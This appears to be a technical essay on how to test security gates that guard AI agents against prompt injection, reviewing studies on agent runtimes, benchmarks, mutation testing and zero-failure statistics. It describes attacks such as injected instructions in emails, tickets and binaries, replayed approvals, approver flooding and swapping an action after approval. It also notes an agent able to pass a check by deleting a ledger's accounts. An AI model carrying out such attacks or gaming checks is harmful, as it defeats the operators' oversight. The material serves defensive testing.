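The same comparison can run in a live system. The gate in *Same Facts, Different Decision* (2026) removes the untrusted comments from a request, queries the model for a decision without them, and returns that decision. If the decision with the comments was different, the gate holds the change and reports an attempted manipulation. This requires an extra query to the model. When the answer without the comments falls on the boundary between two decisions, the gate sends the case to a human reviewer.

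### Eight invariants in an agent runtime

In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Ting Liu applies many of these precautions to software that runs tools for AI agents. The software uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Liu defines eight invariants, which in plain terms are:

1. Text that describes a tool or task grants no permission.
2. A user's approval cannot replace a missing permission.
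3. The runtime checks the resource that an operation will really touch, whatever resource the caller names.
4. A permission counts only for the caller who holds it.
5. Each call must match a current permission for that operation and resource.
6. An explicit transfer of stored data must satisfy rules about its owner, its lifetime and the kinds of data that the destination accepts.
7. Every refusal leaves a record tied to that attempt.
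8. Protocol messages must carry the required context, and an approval covers one request, once.

The first of these closely resembles the refund invariant: if the structured permissions stay fixed, changing the text must not change the decision.

The main test has 18 attacks and 25 legitimate workflows, each starting from a fresh state. A script issues the forbidden request, so the result does not depend on whether a model follows an injected instruction. The simulated tools record the target and full content of every write in one ledger, and every delivery to an outside party in another. The scorer can therefore distinguish a legitimate first write from a second write made by replaying an old approval. A single observer program applies the same rules to the evidence from all five configurations.

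| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Prevented | Inconclusive | Legitimate workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No authorization checks | 18 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Common safeguards, with an operator who approves every prompt | 11 | 7 | 0 | 24 |
| Common safeguards, with an operator who declines high-risk prompts | 3 | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| HCP, Liu's own runtime | 0 | 18 | 0 | 25 |
| A separate gateway that enforces the same eight invariants | 0 | 18 | 0 | 25 |

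The inconclusive run was a replay attack, which reuses an approval after a legitimate first write. The operator had declined the first write, so there was no used approval to replay. The run was not counted as prevention because it didn't test the defence.

Another case shows why the observer scores effects separately from log entries. Under the common safeguards, a caller requested data after losing access to it and received an empty response, but the system did not log an adequate refusal. The observer scored the attack as prevented and the record as insufficient. If the score had depended only on a logged refusal, the attack would have counted as successful even though no data leaked.

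The two perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. Liu designed the two controllers, the attacks and the scoring, and built the attacks around the same eight properties that the controllers enforce.

Liu also tested live models on 24 tasks from AgentDojo, which simulates email, banking, travel and messaging. With no controller, the model deepseek-v4-pro achieved four of the attacker's goals. With either controller in place, it achieved none, and the controllers blocked all ten calls it made toward such goals. The payload reached the other model, gpt-6.1-sol, in 141 of 144 sessions, but the model never attempted the attacker's goal. Its sessions therefore give no evidence about how well the controllers block attacks.

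### Removing 16 checks

Liu then removed 16 checks from HCP, one at a time, and ran all 43 cases against each altered copy of the source code. This kind of experiment is called an ablation, and a later section covers its use as a general check on a test suite.

Nine of the removals let at least one attack through, and removing the check that a permission matches the call let six attacks through. The other seven let none through. One of those seven only switched off the audit log, which does not block anything. The other six created real vulnerabilities, which Liu demonstrated with separate tests written for each check.

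In one of these, Liu made HCP trust the caller's claim about which resource it wanted. All 18 attacks still failed, because each was either blocked by another check or did not rely on a false claim about the resource. A separate test, in which the caller named one resource and the operation accessed another, produced an unauthorized read.

Removing the approval check left three of the 18 attacks inconclusive, which might have alerted a tester. With any one of the other five checks missing, HCP would still have scored 18 out of 18 and completed all 25 legitimate workflows.

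### Replaying 3,299 calls

In the AgentDojo sessions, the controllers allowed a write only if its important fields matched the benchmark's reference solution. They might therefore have refused harmless variations, such as the right date in a different format. To check for this, Liu replayed 3,299 recorded calls from these sessions and from a follow-up with three more models. The controllers had denied 241 of the calls, all of them writes.

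Liu reconsidered the 241 denials under three looser rules. The first accepted equivalent date and time formats. The second also accepted equivalent names for a city. The third accepted the same date and time formats as the first and ignored letter case and surrounding spaces in fields that identify a person or account. None of the rules changed any of the denials.

A fourth rule, included as a control, approved everything. It changed all 241 decisions, which confirmed that the replay could register a change. Liu also replayed 110 sessions up to the first changed decision in each and carried out that one call. In four of these sessions, the call completed an attacker's goal.

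This replay holds the calls fixed and varies the rule, the reverse of the refund trial. It applied the looser rules only to the 241 denied calls, with zero changes. Using the headline number and quoting the result as zero in 3,299 would overstate the evidence almost fourteenfold.

Liu concludes from the zero only that the differences the three rules cover did not cause the recorded denials. Liu classified 219 of the denied writes as different in substance from the reference solution and 15 as using a tool that the solution did not use, and left six unresolved. The only write Liu classified as equivalent differed in a field that the tool ignores, and none of the three rules would have allowed it. Liu wrote the rules after inspecting the data, so the replay is exploratory and not an independent test of them.

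The zero result does not show that the looser rules are safe. In a separate probe, Liu found that ignoring letter case in an identity field can admit a different recipient. If "Anna-K" and "anna-k" are two accounts, permission to pay one also allows payment to the other. None of the 241 recorded denials resulted from such a pair, so the replay could not reveal the problem.

### Hidden run state

A test can give the same result every time and still depend on a detail nobody meant to test. Bounite and Iklassov (2026) found this in Agent Security Bench, as reported in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*. They used 400 of its cases. Each case pairs a user's task with an attack and is scored on whether the attack succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which it did.

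In one case, an agent acting as a psychological counselor has two harmless tools and one supplied by the attacker. Bounite and Iklassov ran this case twice with the model Llama-3.1-8B on the same server. The attack failed the first time and succeeded the second. The only difference was the hash seed, a number that Python normally picks at random when a program starts and that affects the order in which it lists unordered collections. The benchmark stores the tool names in such a collection, so the seed determined whether the attacker's tool came last or first in the list given to the model.

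They call such details content-free state, because they carry no information about the agent, the attack or the defence. They require decision noninterference, which means that this state must not influence any verdict. If y(c, n) is the verdict on case c in a run with state n, then y(c, n) and y(c, n′) must have the same probability distribution for every case c and every pair of states n and n′. On a deterministic server, the two verdicts must be equal. This is the refund equation with the hash seed in place of the email and the benchmark's verdict in place of the gate's decision.

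To measure how far a system falls short, they define the influence of a change of state as the share of cases whose verdict differs between the two runs:

I(n, n′) = (number of cases with y(c, n) ≠ y(c, n′)) / (number of cases compared).

The floor is the influence measured between a run and a plain rerun with the same state. Only influence above the floor is evidence about the state.

With a fixed seed on the same server, reruns were identical for all seven agents, so the floor was zero. A different seed changed up to 17% of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts, but its attack success rate varied by only 5 points across five seeds because most of the changes cancelled out. For example, if 40 of 400 verdicts change from failed attack to success and 28 change the other way, 17% of verdicts have changed, but the success rate rises by only 3 points. Comparing totals can therefore miss changes that comparing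 individual cases would reveal. A gate that allows 40% of refunds with both ordinary and hostile emails may still have changed many of its decisions.

The verdict never changed in the 5,439 comparisons where two different seeds happened to produce the same tool order, which is strong evidence that tool order was the cause. Sorting the tools by name would make the order repeatable but biased, because the attackers' capitalized tool names sort ahead of the harmless tools' lower-case names. Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate was 48.2% with the sorted list and 29.5% with the list reversed. Bounite and Iklassov instead shuffled the tools in each case with a recorded random key. After that, changing the hash seed did not alter any verdicts for the seven agents.

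A gate that uses a language model can have the same weakness. In one test, six of seven models changed their decisions on 17–91% of 98 proposed actions when the same evidence appeared in a different order. The party requesting an action often assembles the evidence, so an attacker might be able to choose the order. Asking the model about three shuffled versions of the evidence, and accepting only a unanimous answer, reduced contradictory decisions from 3–47% of actions to 0–2%. This required three model calls per decision and left 5–65% of actions undecided, depending on the model.

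### Separating the payload from ordinary variation

Models behind commercial services often have a floor above zero. Identical reruns changed 13.8% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts on Agent Security Bench and 8.1% of Gemini 4 Argon's. If the refund gate had a floor of 8%, about 800 of the 10,000 trials would show a decision change even if every payload were harmless. The tester has to measure that floor by repeating the baseline runs before attributing a changed decision to an email.

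Hostile emails can still affect the gate's decisions when the disagreement rate matches the floor. Suppose the gate allows a certain refund 50% of the time with an ordinary email and 60% of the time with a hostile one. Two runs with the ordinary email disagree half the time, and so do one ordinary and one hostile run, since 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Counting disagreements between pairs would miss the effect, so the tester must run both versions many times and compare how often the gate allows the refund.

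### Failed runs scored as secure

Agent Security Bench records whether an attack succeeded or failed, but has no third verdict for a run that did not work. Bounite and Iklassov mistakenly launched four runs with software that sent messages in a format the models could not accept. The server rejected all 400 requests in each run, so none reached a model. The benchmark still reported an attack success rate of 0% for each run, the best possible score.

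Partial failures are harder to notice. One defence in the benchmark places markers around the user's task. With this defence, the model Mistral-Nemo-12B could not accept up to 71 of the 400 requests, and the benchmark counted these rejected requests as stopped attacks. The defence therefore appeared neutral, with a reported attack success rate of 30.0%, compared with 30.5% without it. In the 320 cases that reached the model in every run compared, the rate rose from 30.3% without the defence to 35.6% with it.

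Bounite and Iklassov mark a case as inconclusive if the server rejects the request, the software crashes, or the output breaks off before the agent acts. If the agent makes no tool call, they count the attack as failed, because the run still measured the agent's behaviour. They report inactivity separately, since an agent that does nothing is not a safer version of one that works. For the defence with the largest attributable reduction in successful attacks, 69% of the attacks it stopped on Mistral-Nemo-12B ended without a tool call.

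Leaving out inconclusive runs creates some uncertainty. In one run with the marker defence, attacks succeeded in 120 of 329 conclusive cases, or 36.5%. The other 71 cases could have gone either way, so the rate for all 400 is between 30.0% and 47.8%. Similarly, if 300 of the 10,000 refund trials were inconclusive, there could be up to 300 decision changes even if none were observed, so the number of inconclusive trials belongs in the report.

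### Evidence that an attacker can write

Suppose the tester's script marks a refund trial as held whenever the log contains the words "refund refused". If the log quotes the customer's email, the sender can put those words in the email, and the script may score the trial as held even though the refund was paid.

Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, studied the opposite error, in which a security tool wrongly reports that an attack succeeded. They examined 15 mechanisms that one tool uses to confirm its findings and forged a confirmation in nine. All nine based their decision on data that an attacker controls, while the other six relied on something the attacker could not supply. Mechanisms that used a fixed rule to make the decision took less effort to fool than those that used a language model.

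This criterion was then used to predict the results for 16 further mechanisms before any of them was attacked. All 16 predictions were correct, though only 13 were correct under the more limited attacker originally specified. Moving the decisive evidence to a channel the attacker could not write to cut the forgery success rate from 97% to 0%.

In the refund trial, the tester can likewise score payments from the substitute bank's ledger. A hostile email may cause a payment, but its sender cannot write or delete the ledger entry. Fujiyama and Shamim found that their protection fails if the machine under test is itself the adversary. The tester should therefore keep the ledger on a separate machine that the shop's software cannot alter. Otherwise, a payload that took control of the shop's server could erase the record of the payment it had caused.

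## Could the trials have detected a violation?

If a tester's script sends its 10,000 hostile emails to an address that the shop's software never reads, the gate decides without them and the suite reports zero decision changes. A sound gate would give the same result. To tell the two apart, the tester needs evidence that a violation would have shown up, which takes four checks:

1. The payload arrived at the last component that is supposed to read it.
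2. The code through which the payload could affect the decision ran.
3. The scoring rule returns "violated" when it receives the records of a violation.
4. The suite reports a decision change when the tester runs it on a deliberately broken version of the gate, which serves as a positive control.

The fourth check partly covers the other three, because the suite can flag a broken gate only if the payload arrived, the faulty code ran and the scoring rule detected the violation. But it covers them only for the faults the tester planted, and when it fails, the first three checks help explain why.

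### Hostile strings that gave the gate nothing to refuse

*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies AI assistants for reverse engineering, which means finding out what a compiled program does. The author of a suspicious program can plant text in it, such as an instruction to skip a check, and the analysis tools will extract that text and pass it to the assistant. The assistant proposes tool actions, and a gate compares each proposal with what the human analyst has authorized.

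One experiment used 20 programs and two models, for a total of 40 cases. Without protections, the models proposed the planted unsafe action in 35 of them. When the software presented the extracted text strictly as data, they still proposed it in 15. Those 15 proposals tested the gate, which denied all of them. The gate also authorized the matching action in all 40 cases where the analyst had asked for it.

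A further experiment used 16 new programs and output from three real analysis tools. The planted string reached the models in all 32 sessions, but neither model proposed the unsafe action, so the gate had nothing to refuse. A gate that allowed everything would also have produced 0 unsafe actions, and it would have passed the accompanying test, in which the real gate authorized all 32 legitimate requests. Santos-Grueiro therefore counts these sessions as exposure to the attack and draws no conclusion from them about the gate's refusals. A second gate in the same study, which guards stored notes, also never received the forbidden request it was meant to stop.

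The refund trials avoid part of this problem because the tester submits the €250 request directly, so the gate has to decide in every trial. The emails can still get lost before they are processed. To check, the tester can put a different random string in each email and search for it in the inputs to the summarizing step and to the code that builds the request record. Finding the string in the gate's input would be a warning, since the gate is not supposed to receive the email.

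### "Never violated" and "covered"

A payload can arrive without triggering the relevant code. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (Farchi, 2026) addresses this problem in a case study of online banking. ChatGPT wrote a simulation of transfers between six accounts, and Farchi did not read the code line by line. Confidence in the simulation came largely from a proof about the specification and a check during each run that transfers never changed the total amount of money.

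If every transfer in a run fails for lack of funds, the total never changes, but the run has not tested a single successful transfer. Farchi therefore distinguishes an invariant that a run has "never violated" from one that it has "covered". Coverage requires that every kind of execution that could break the invariant has occurred, with the check in place. Asked what this would take, ChatGPT proposed five obligations:

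1. Compare the total before and after every transfer, whether immediate or planned for later.
2. Include at least one successful and one failed transfer of each type.
3. Include transfers between different users and different accounts.
4. Observe planned transfers when the system stores them, while they wait and when they run.
5. Include at least one stage with several transfers, and check the total after each.

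None of the five obligations on the list requires a transfer from an account to itself, though Farchi judged the list adequate and an AI-generated program reported that the simulation met all five. Suppose the code reads both balances before it writes either. If an account holding €100 sends itself €30, the code calculates €70 for the sender and €130 for the recipient, then writes both to the same account in that order. The account ends with €130, which is €30 too much. The proof doesn't exclude this error either, because it treats the two accounts as different. The simulation picks accounts at random, so it may have produced such transfers, but a run could reach 100% coverage without one. Farchi acknowledges that the argument for coverage is informal and that one person wrote the specification and judged the results.

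A comparable list for the refund gate would require permitted and forbidden refunds, and hostile emails that exercise the record builder, the summarizing step and the timeout handler. If all 50 payloads are short, the timeout handler never runs, and the 10,000 trials provide no evidence about it.

A test can run code without checking its result. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compared the share of code lines that test suites ran with the share of planted faults they detected. Most suites ran nearly every line, but their detection rates varied widely. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.11, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Suites with more test functions tended to detect a smaller share of the faults, with a correlation of −0.31.

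### Scoring rules that cannot fail

A scoring rule can miss every violation if it takes its expected answer from the code under test. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) reports this flaw in the tests of an air traffic control simulator. An aircraft waiting to land flies a racetrack-shaped pattern whose width is twice the aircraft's turning radius. One planted fault changed the speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the pattern 24% too narrow. The test allowed an error of 6%, but it passed because it calculated the expected width by calling the simulator's turning-radius function at the same wrong speed.

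Canedo then replaced values from the simulator with values from outside it, without adding any new assertions. Detection rose from 12 (26%) to 21 (46%) of the 46 planted faults in that part of the program. The measurements come from one author's study of one system, but the mechanism also applies to the refund gate. Suppose an absolute test reads the current limit from the gate's own code. If a fault lets the email raise the limit to €5,000, the test will use €5,000 too and accept the €250 refund. The tester should take the €100 limit from the shop's written policy instead.

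A relative trial takes its baseline from the gate on purpose, because it tests only whether the email changes the decision.

A rule can also pass because it has nothing to examine. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software that has an AI agent repeat a task until a gate accepts the result. One gate checked that an accounting ledger had equal debits and credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger satisfies both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting the accounts. The researchers found 14 tests with this flaw in their own test suite, three of them security tests. One of the three checked that no tool accepts a file path, and it still passed after the researchers stopped the system from registering any tools.

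Their measuring program had a similar flaw. It returned no verdict for some types of gate and left them out of every count, so it covered only 34 tasks instead of 57. After they repaired it, the program returned "the gate could not run" for 84 of 233 damaged test files. It also dropped those files from the denominator, which made the remaining results look perfect.

The refund tester can guard against this by confirming that there are 10,000 records, each with a verdict, before counting the changes. The tester can also check that the scoring rule correctly classifies a few hand-made records with known answers, such as a logged refusal with €250 in the bank's ledger.

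### Ten broken refund gates

Mutation testing measures a test suite by planting faults in the program and counting how many the suite catches. Each altered copy, usually with a single fault, is called a mutant. The mutation score is the number of mutants caught divided by the number that break the requirement. Hriţcu and colleagues planted faults to compare generators, and Ting Liu planted them by removing 16 checks from an agent runtime.

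Suppose the tester makes ten mutants of the refund gate, each of which lets the email affect the outcome, and runs the 10,000-trial suite on each.

| Planted fault | Caught? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the refund limit from the email | Yes | A payload claims a limit of €5,000 |
| Lets the summarizing step fill in "manager approved" | Yes | A payload claims that a manager approved |
| Copies the email into the record without escaping quotation marks | Yes | A payload adds a second "limit" field |
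| Takes the currency of the refund from the email | Yes | A payload says the amount is in yen |
| Treats text hidden in the email's formatting code as a staff note | Yes | One encoding hides the payload there |
| Skips the limit if the sender claims to work in finance | Yes | A payload makes that claim |
| Refuses any refund if the email mentions a chargeback | Yes | The gate refuses a permitted refund |
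| Records a refusal but pays if the email says "urgent" | Yes | The bank's ledger shows the payment |
| Allows the refund if a long email causes a timeout | No | No payload is long enough |
| Loads the customer record for any order number in the email | No | All the test customers have the same limit |

Each mutant needs its own baseline runs with an ordinary email. If the tester compared the mutant's decisions with those of the original gate, the suite would also flag faults that have nothing to do with the email, such as a limit of €200 instead of €100. The tester also needs a time limit for each mutant. One of Bhardwaj and colleagues' mutants ran forever, so the test that should have failed never finished. They recommend counting such a mutant as caught and recording the timeout separately.

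The suite missed two faults for different reasons. The timeout fault never took effect because nothing in the suite triggered it, but a longer email would expose it. The customer-record fault did take effect when a payload quoted another customer's order number, but both customers had a €100 limit, so the decision stayed the same. Giving the customers different limits or comparing the loaded records would expose it. If the scoring rule had used only the gate's log, the suite would also have missed the "urgent" fault, because the rule would have been too weak to detect it.

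After making these changes, the tester has to run the improved suite on the real gate. The original trials found no violations, but they gave no evidence about timeouts and could not have detected a swapped record, so the improved suite may find a violation.

### Why 80% is not a probability of security

The suite caught eight of the ten mutants, a mutation score of 80%. That score measures how well the suite detects those ten faults. It would be the same whether the real gate was sound or had a serious fault that the suite misses.

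The score also depends on which mutants the tester chose to list. If the tester added ten more that read the limit from the email in slightly different ways, the suite would probably catch them all and score 18 out of 20, or 90%, without having improved.

Even if the suite caught 80% of the faulty gates that a shop might build, the chance that a passing gate is secure would depend on how common faults are. Suppose 50 of every 100 gates are faulty. The 50 sound gates pass, along with 10 of the faulty ones, so one in six passing gates has a fault. If only five in 100 are faulty, about one in 100 passing gates has a fault.

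The tester also has to decide which mutants count, based on the requirement. A version that allows every refund does not break the invariant about emails, so it belongs in the test of absolute correctness and not in this score. If the tester dropped the two missed mutants because the suite detected no difference, the score would become 8 out of 8. Bhardwaj and colleagues make the same point about testing a gate with defective files. If the tester discards every defective file that the gate misses, the measured error rate is zero however bad the gate is. They therefore label each file according to the edit, before running the gate on it.

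### Checkers that must reject a broken model

A project can also keep planted faults in its automatic tests, to test after every change whether the checker still catches them. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) does this for a runtime whose central rule is that no action may occur without a valid, single-use permission token. A program checks all 291 reachable states of a simplified model of the runtime for violations.

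Soni thinks a checker that cannot fail proves nothing, so the project also includes models with deliberate faults that the checker must reject. One lets an action bypass the gate, and the checker finds the violation in four steps. Another lets a component act after its supervisor has stopped it, which takes eight steps to demonstrate, and a third lets a component use a token twice, which takes five. If someone accidentally changes the checker so that it accepts everything, these tests fail and block the release. As the runtime grew, Soni added 37 more broken models, and the checkers rejected them all.

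These results show that the checkers can find the supplied faults, but they cover only small models, and the real code may behave differently. To reduce that gap, Soni replays recorded runs through the model and requires the model to accept them. Soni also wrote the runtime, the rules and the broken models, and describes the results as self-graded.

### One author for the gate and the attacks

If the programmer who wrote the refund gate also writes the 50 payloads, the payloads will probably cover the attacks the programmer thought of while writing the gate. Someone who never considered timeouts would leave them out of both. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that such a test shows only that the programmer was consistent. They say a measurement is informative only if the process that creates the defective cases does not consult the gate.

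They enforce part of this automatically. Their generator takes a file that a gate has accepted, such as a contract or a ledger, and damages it so that the gate should reject it. A test examines the structure of the generator's source code and stops the build if any part of it imports a gate, reads a gate's source code, behaves differently depending on the task's name, or starts another program. The researchers list four ways in which information about the gate can still get through:

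- The generator starts from files that the gate has accepted, so the form of those files reflects what the gate requires.
- The gate's reference data may be in an ordinary data file, which the generator is allowed to open.
- The people who wrote the generator remember the gates, and they developed it while they were repairing them.
- The generator could work out the name of a module while running and then import it, whereas the test recognizes only names written out in the code.

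Five AI agents were also asked to write defective files. Each agent saw the task's stated purpose and an accepted file, but not the gate's code. Their 38 files exposed 16 defects in the gates. One approach was to keep a contract's required heading but reverse the obligation beneath it.

The researchers repaired 47 gate defects. The gates then accepted none of the 171 defective files from the generator or the 38 from the agents. The researchers left the gates unchanged and wrote new ways of damaging files, and the gates accepted 14 of 60 defective files (23.3%). The original generator had emptied or replaced whole files, while the new one kept the structure and removed the content. Three gates approved legal documents that had all the required headings but no text under them.

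The count was initially 21 of 67, but the researchers read all 21 accepted files and found that seven were not defective. One task, for example, required that tests contain no fixed delays. Emptying the tests removed any delays, so the gate correctly accepted the file.

The earlier zero therefore showed that the gates no longer failed on cases that had already guided their repair. The same applies to a refund gate that someone fixes until all 10,000 trials pass. Rerunning those trials can catch old faults that return, but it gives little evidence about new ones. The tester needs new payloads, preferably from someone who knows the invariant and how the shop works but hasn't seen the gate's code. The drawback is that this person might not think to try an email long enough to cause a timeout, which someone who had read the code would know to do.

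The same researchers created the new damage methods, and they call shared authorship the strongest threat to their results. Two outside AI agents audited the software and found three defects that neither set of damaged files could have exposed. In each, a check relied on a result supplied by the thing it was checking. For example, one rule required every approval to include a reason, but the check used the reason's own report of whether it was empty.

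Using a language model as the second author does not guarantee independence either. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite related work in which two copies of one model worked on the same missions. In 90% of the missions where at least one copy failed, both did. Switching to a different model reduced the overlap, but switching only the vendor did not. That experiment compared agents doing tasks, so it is unclear how far the result applies to a gate and its attacks.

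### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

A test suite might catch simple planted faults and still miss the mistakes programmers really make. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) says that artificial faults need to be as close as possible to real ones for mutation testing to measure a suite well. *Mind the Gap* (2023) cites a finding by Just and colleagues that 73% of real faults correspond to common types of mutation, so about a quarter do not. According to *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), Andrews and colleagues found that carefully selected mutants gave a good indication of whether a suite would detect real faults, while faults planted by hand could make the suite look worse than it was.

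It is less clear whether a suite with a higher mutation score catches more real faults. Papadakis and colleagues studied C and Java programs with known bugs. According to *Identifying and Replicating Code Patterns Driving Performance Regressions in Software Systems* (2025), they found that raising the score significantly improved the detection of real faults, but that the correlation was weak and depended on the size of the suite.

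*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the comparison with more than 100,000 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Across models, the mutation score correlated strongly (0.863) with the number of real bugs detected. That figure rests on 13 data points, one for each model and setting, and calculating the score another way reduced it to 0.493, which was not statistically significant. Among suites written by the same model, the relationship was weak. The refund tester who raises a suite's score from 80% to 100% is also comparing suites from a single source, and so should not expect a proportional gain in real faults detected.

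These results come from tests that the models wrote after seeing correct code. Zhao and colleagues say that mutation testing does not apply when the code already contains a bug, because it starts from a suite that passes on the original program. A test that exposes the bug fails and has to be left out. In one example, a method wrongly reported that two pieces of text with the same contents were different, and a model that saw this code wrote a test requiring the wrong answer.

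The refund gate may be in this position too. If it still has a fault after 10,000 trials without a decision change, those trials missed it, however many planted faults they catch. The studies also concern ordinary program bugs, so they don't establish how well mutation scores predict whether trials will detect faults in security gates. A tester can make the planted faults more realistic by including mistakes the team has already found and fixed. Bhardwaj and colleagues keep all 47 of their gate defects as permanent test cases for this reason, and the build fails if a gate repeats one of them.

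## What can be inferred statistically from zero decision changes?

The refund tester ran 10,000 trials and saw no decision change. If the trials were independent and drawn from the population of inputs the claim covers, the tester could say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.03% of those inputs change a decision. The refund suite does not meet those conditions, because many of its trials are variations on one idea. Its upper limit could be anywhere from 0.03% to about 6%, depending on how similarly those variations behave.

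### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a trial shows a decision change. One trial shows no change with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all show no change with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run without a change would take remarkable luck. The tester looks for the value of p at which the chance of such luck falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

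For n = 10,000, this gives 0.02995%. Any higher rate would produce 10,000 clean trials less than 5% of the time, so this value is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound.

Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. With 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

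*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example that Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983. A dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new dye to 167 patients and see no reactions. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new dye's reaction rate at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the known rate for the old dye. Zero reactions in 167 patients is therefore compatible with the new dye being either much safer or much more dangerous than the old one.

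The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were 0.03%, about one suite in 20 would still show no decision changes. The calculation does not give a 95% probability that this gate's rate is below 0.03%, because finding that probability requires a prior belief about the gate, as explained below.

### Three upper limits for 0 in 240

Reports of zero failures often use other formulas, which give different limits for the same data. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that help run computer networks. In each scenario, a model reads a ticket, log or chat message and proposes one action. In the attack scenarios, the text contains an injected instruction or a false claim, such as a manager's approval that nobody gave. A gate allows a configuration change only if a separate, trusted record shows an open maintenance window, a change request number, and an approval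 for that tool, device and patch.

The study ran 80 attack scenarios on three models, for 240 runs. Without a defence, 198 runs ended in an unsafe action, while none did with the gate. This test is absolute because it counts unsafe actions rather than changes from a baseline, but the statistics are the same.

| Method | Formula for zero failures | Upper limit for n = 240 | Chance of 0 in 240 at that limit |
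|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, two-sided 95% | z²/(n + z²), with z = 1.96 | 1.58% | 2.2% |
| Exact, two-sided 95% | 1 − 0.025^(1/n) | 1.53% | 2.5% |
| Exact, one-sided 95% | 1 − 0.05^(1/n) | 1.24% | 5.0% |

Shayoni and colleagues report the Wilson limit, which comes from approximating the spread of results with a normal curve. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance that the true rate lies above it and a 2.5% chance that it lies below. With zero failures, the interval starts at zero, so the true rate can't lie below it. The GraphPad statistics software help page *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* points out that such an interval therefore gives 97.5% confidence.

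Any of the three limits is defensible if the report names the method. The choice of method changes the limit by about a quarter, but miscounting the independent trials can change it a hundredfold.

### What p means for deterministic code

If the gate is deterministic, the notice from the finance department either always changes the decision or never does, so whether that email causes a failure is not random.

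*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains why a program that is either correct or incorrect can still have a probability of failure. Its surroundings supply varying inputs, and the program fails when one of them triggers a fault. For the refund gate, p is therefore the share of inputs that change the decision, weighted by how often each input occurs. p is undefined until the tester specifies the inputs and their frequencies.

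The tester could mean several things:

- **The 10,000 trials themselves.** The tester ran them all, so the share is exactly zero and needs no upper limit.
- **The emails that customers send.** The tester could draw a random sample from last year's mailbox, and the rule of three would apply. Hostile emails might be so rare in the sample that the limit would describe ordinary correspondence.
- **The output of a generator.** If a program draws each email afresh from fixed probabilities, the limit applies to the emails that this program produces.
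- **The emails that an attacker will send.** An attacker picks inputs for their effect, so a random sample does not represent them, as a later section explains.

The refund suite fits none of the last three, because the tester wrote the 50 payloads rather than drawing them at random. Quoting 0.03% for emails outside the suite assumes that the payloads resemble a random sample from some larger collection of attack ideas, and no calculation on the results can check that assumption.

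Identical reruns of deterministic code should not count towards n. If the tester counted ten runs of each trial, the rule of three would give 0.003%, a limit ten times lower on the same evidence. If the gate calls a language model, repeats measure how much its answer to one email varies between runs, but they give no information about other emails.

### Runs and distinct cases

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) studies systems that ask a person to approve an AI agent's action before it runs. It reports 27,108 scripted trials with 0 errors. The "0 errors" appears to mean that every trial ran to completion, because many attacks succeeded. For example, flooding a simulated human approver with requests worked in 45–60% of trials against the paper's own defence, with limits on the number of requests. Treating the 0 as a count of successful attacks would give a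 misleading upper limit of 0.011% on the attack success rate.

The trials come from 28 scenario variants, with about 970 trials per variant. Kodathala and colleagues crossed the variants with nine approval designs and several simulated approvers. They ran each combination, or cell, 20 times if the approver behaved randomly and three times if it was deterministic, in which case the three trials were identical.

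For three clean trials, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63% on the rate of decision changes. That figure is meaningless for a deterministic cell, because every run gives the same result. For a cell with a random approver, 20 clean trials give a limit of 14%, which applies only to that approver in that scenario.

Even those 20 trials may provide less evidence than their number suggests. In one attack, the agent gets approval for a harmless action and then substitutes another. The gateway in the paper's defence compares a fingerprint of the new action with that of the approved one and refuses the new action if they differ. The attack failed in all 20 trials. The approver's random choices did not affect that comparison, so the 20 trials amount to one test of the code that stopped the attack.

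Counting repeated runs as separate cases also narrows intervals when there are many failures. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) asked three models to judge 59 disguised dangerous commands, five times each. The models let the command through in 94.7% of calls, with a reported interval of 93.0–96.0%. This exactly matches a Wilson interval that treats all 59 × 3 × 5 = 885 calls as independent. If the 59 commands were the only independent units, the interval would be about 86–98%. The right width lies between the two, because repeated runs and different models disagreed on some commands.

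One defence that NetInjectBench compares with the gate blocks all configuration changes. It let through 12 unsafe actions in 240 runs, all of them requests for sensitive information about the network's layout. Four scenarios produced these failures, each on all three models. Shayoni and colleagues give an interval of 2.88–8.53% for this 5% failure rate. Counting scenarios instead of runs gives 4 failures in 80 and widens the interval to 2.0–12.2%. Counted the same way, the gate has 0 failures in 80, and its one-sided upper limit rises from 1.24% to 3.7%.

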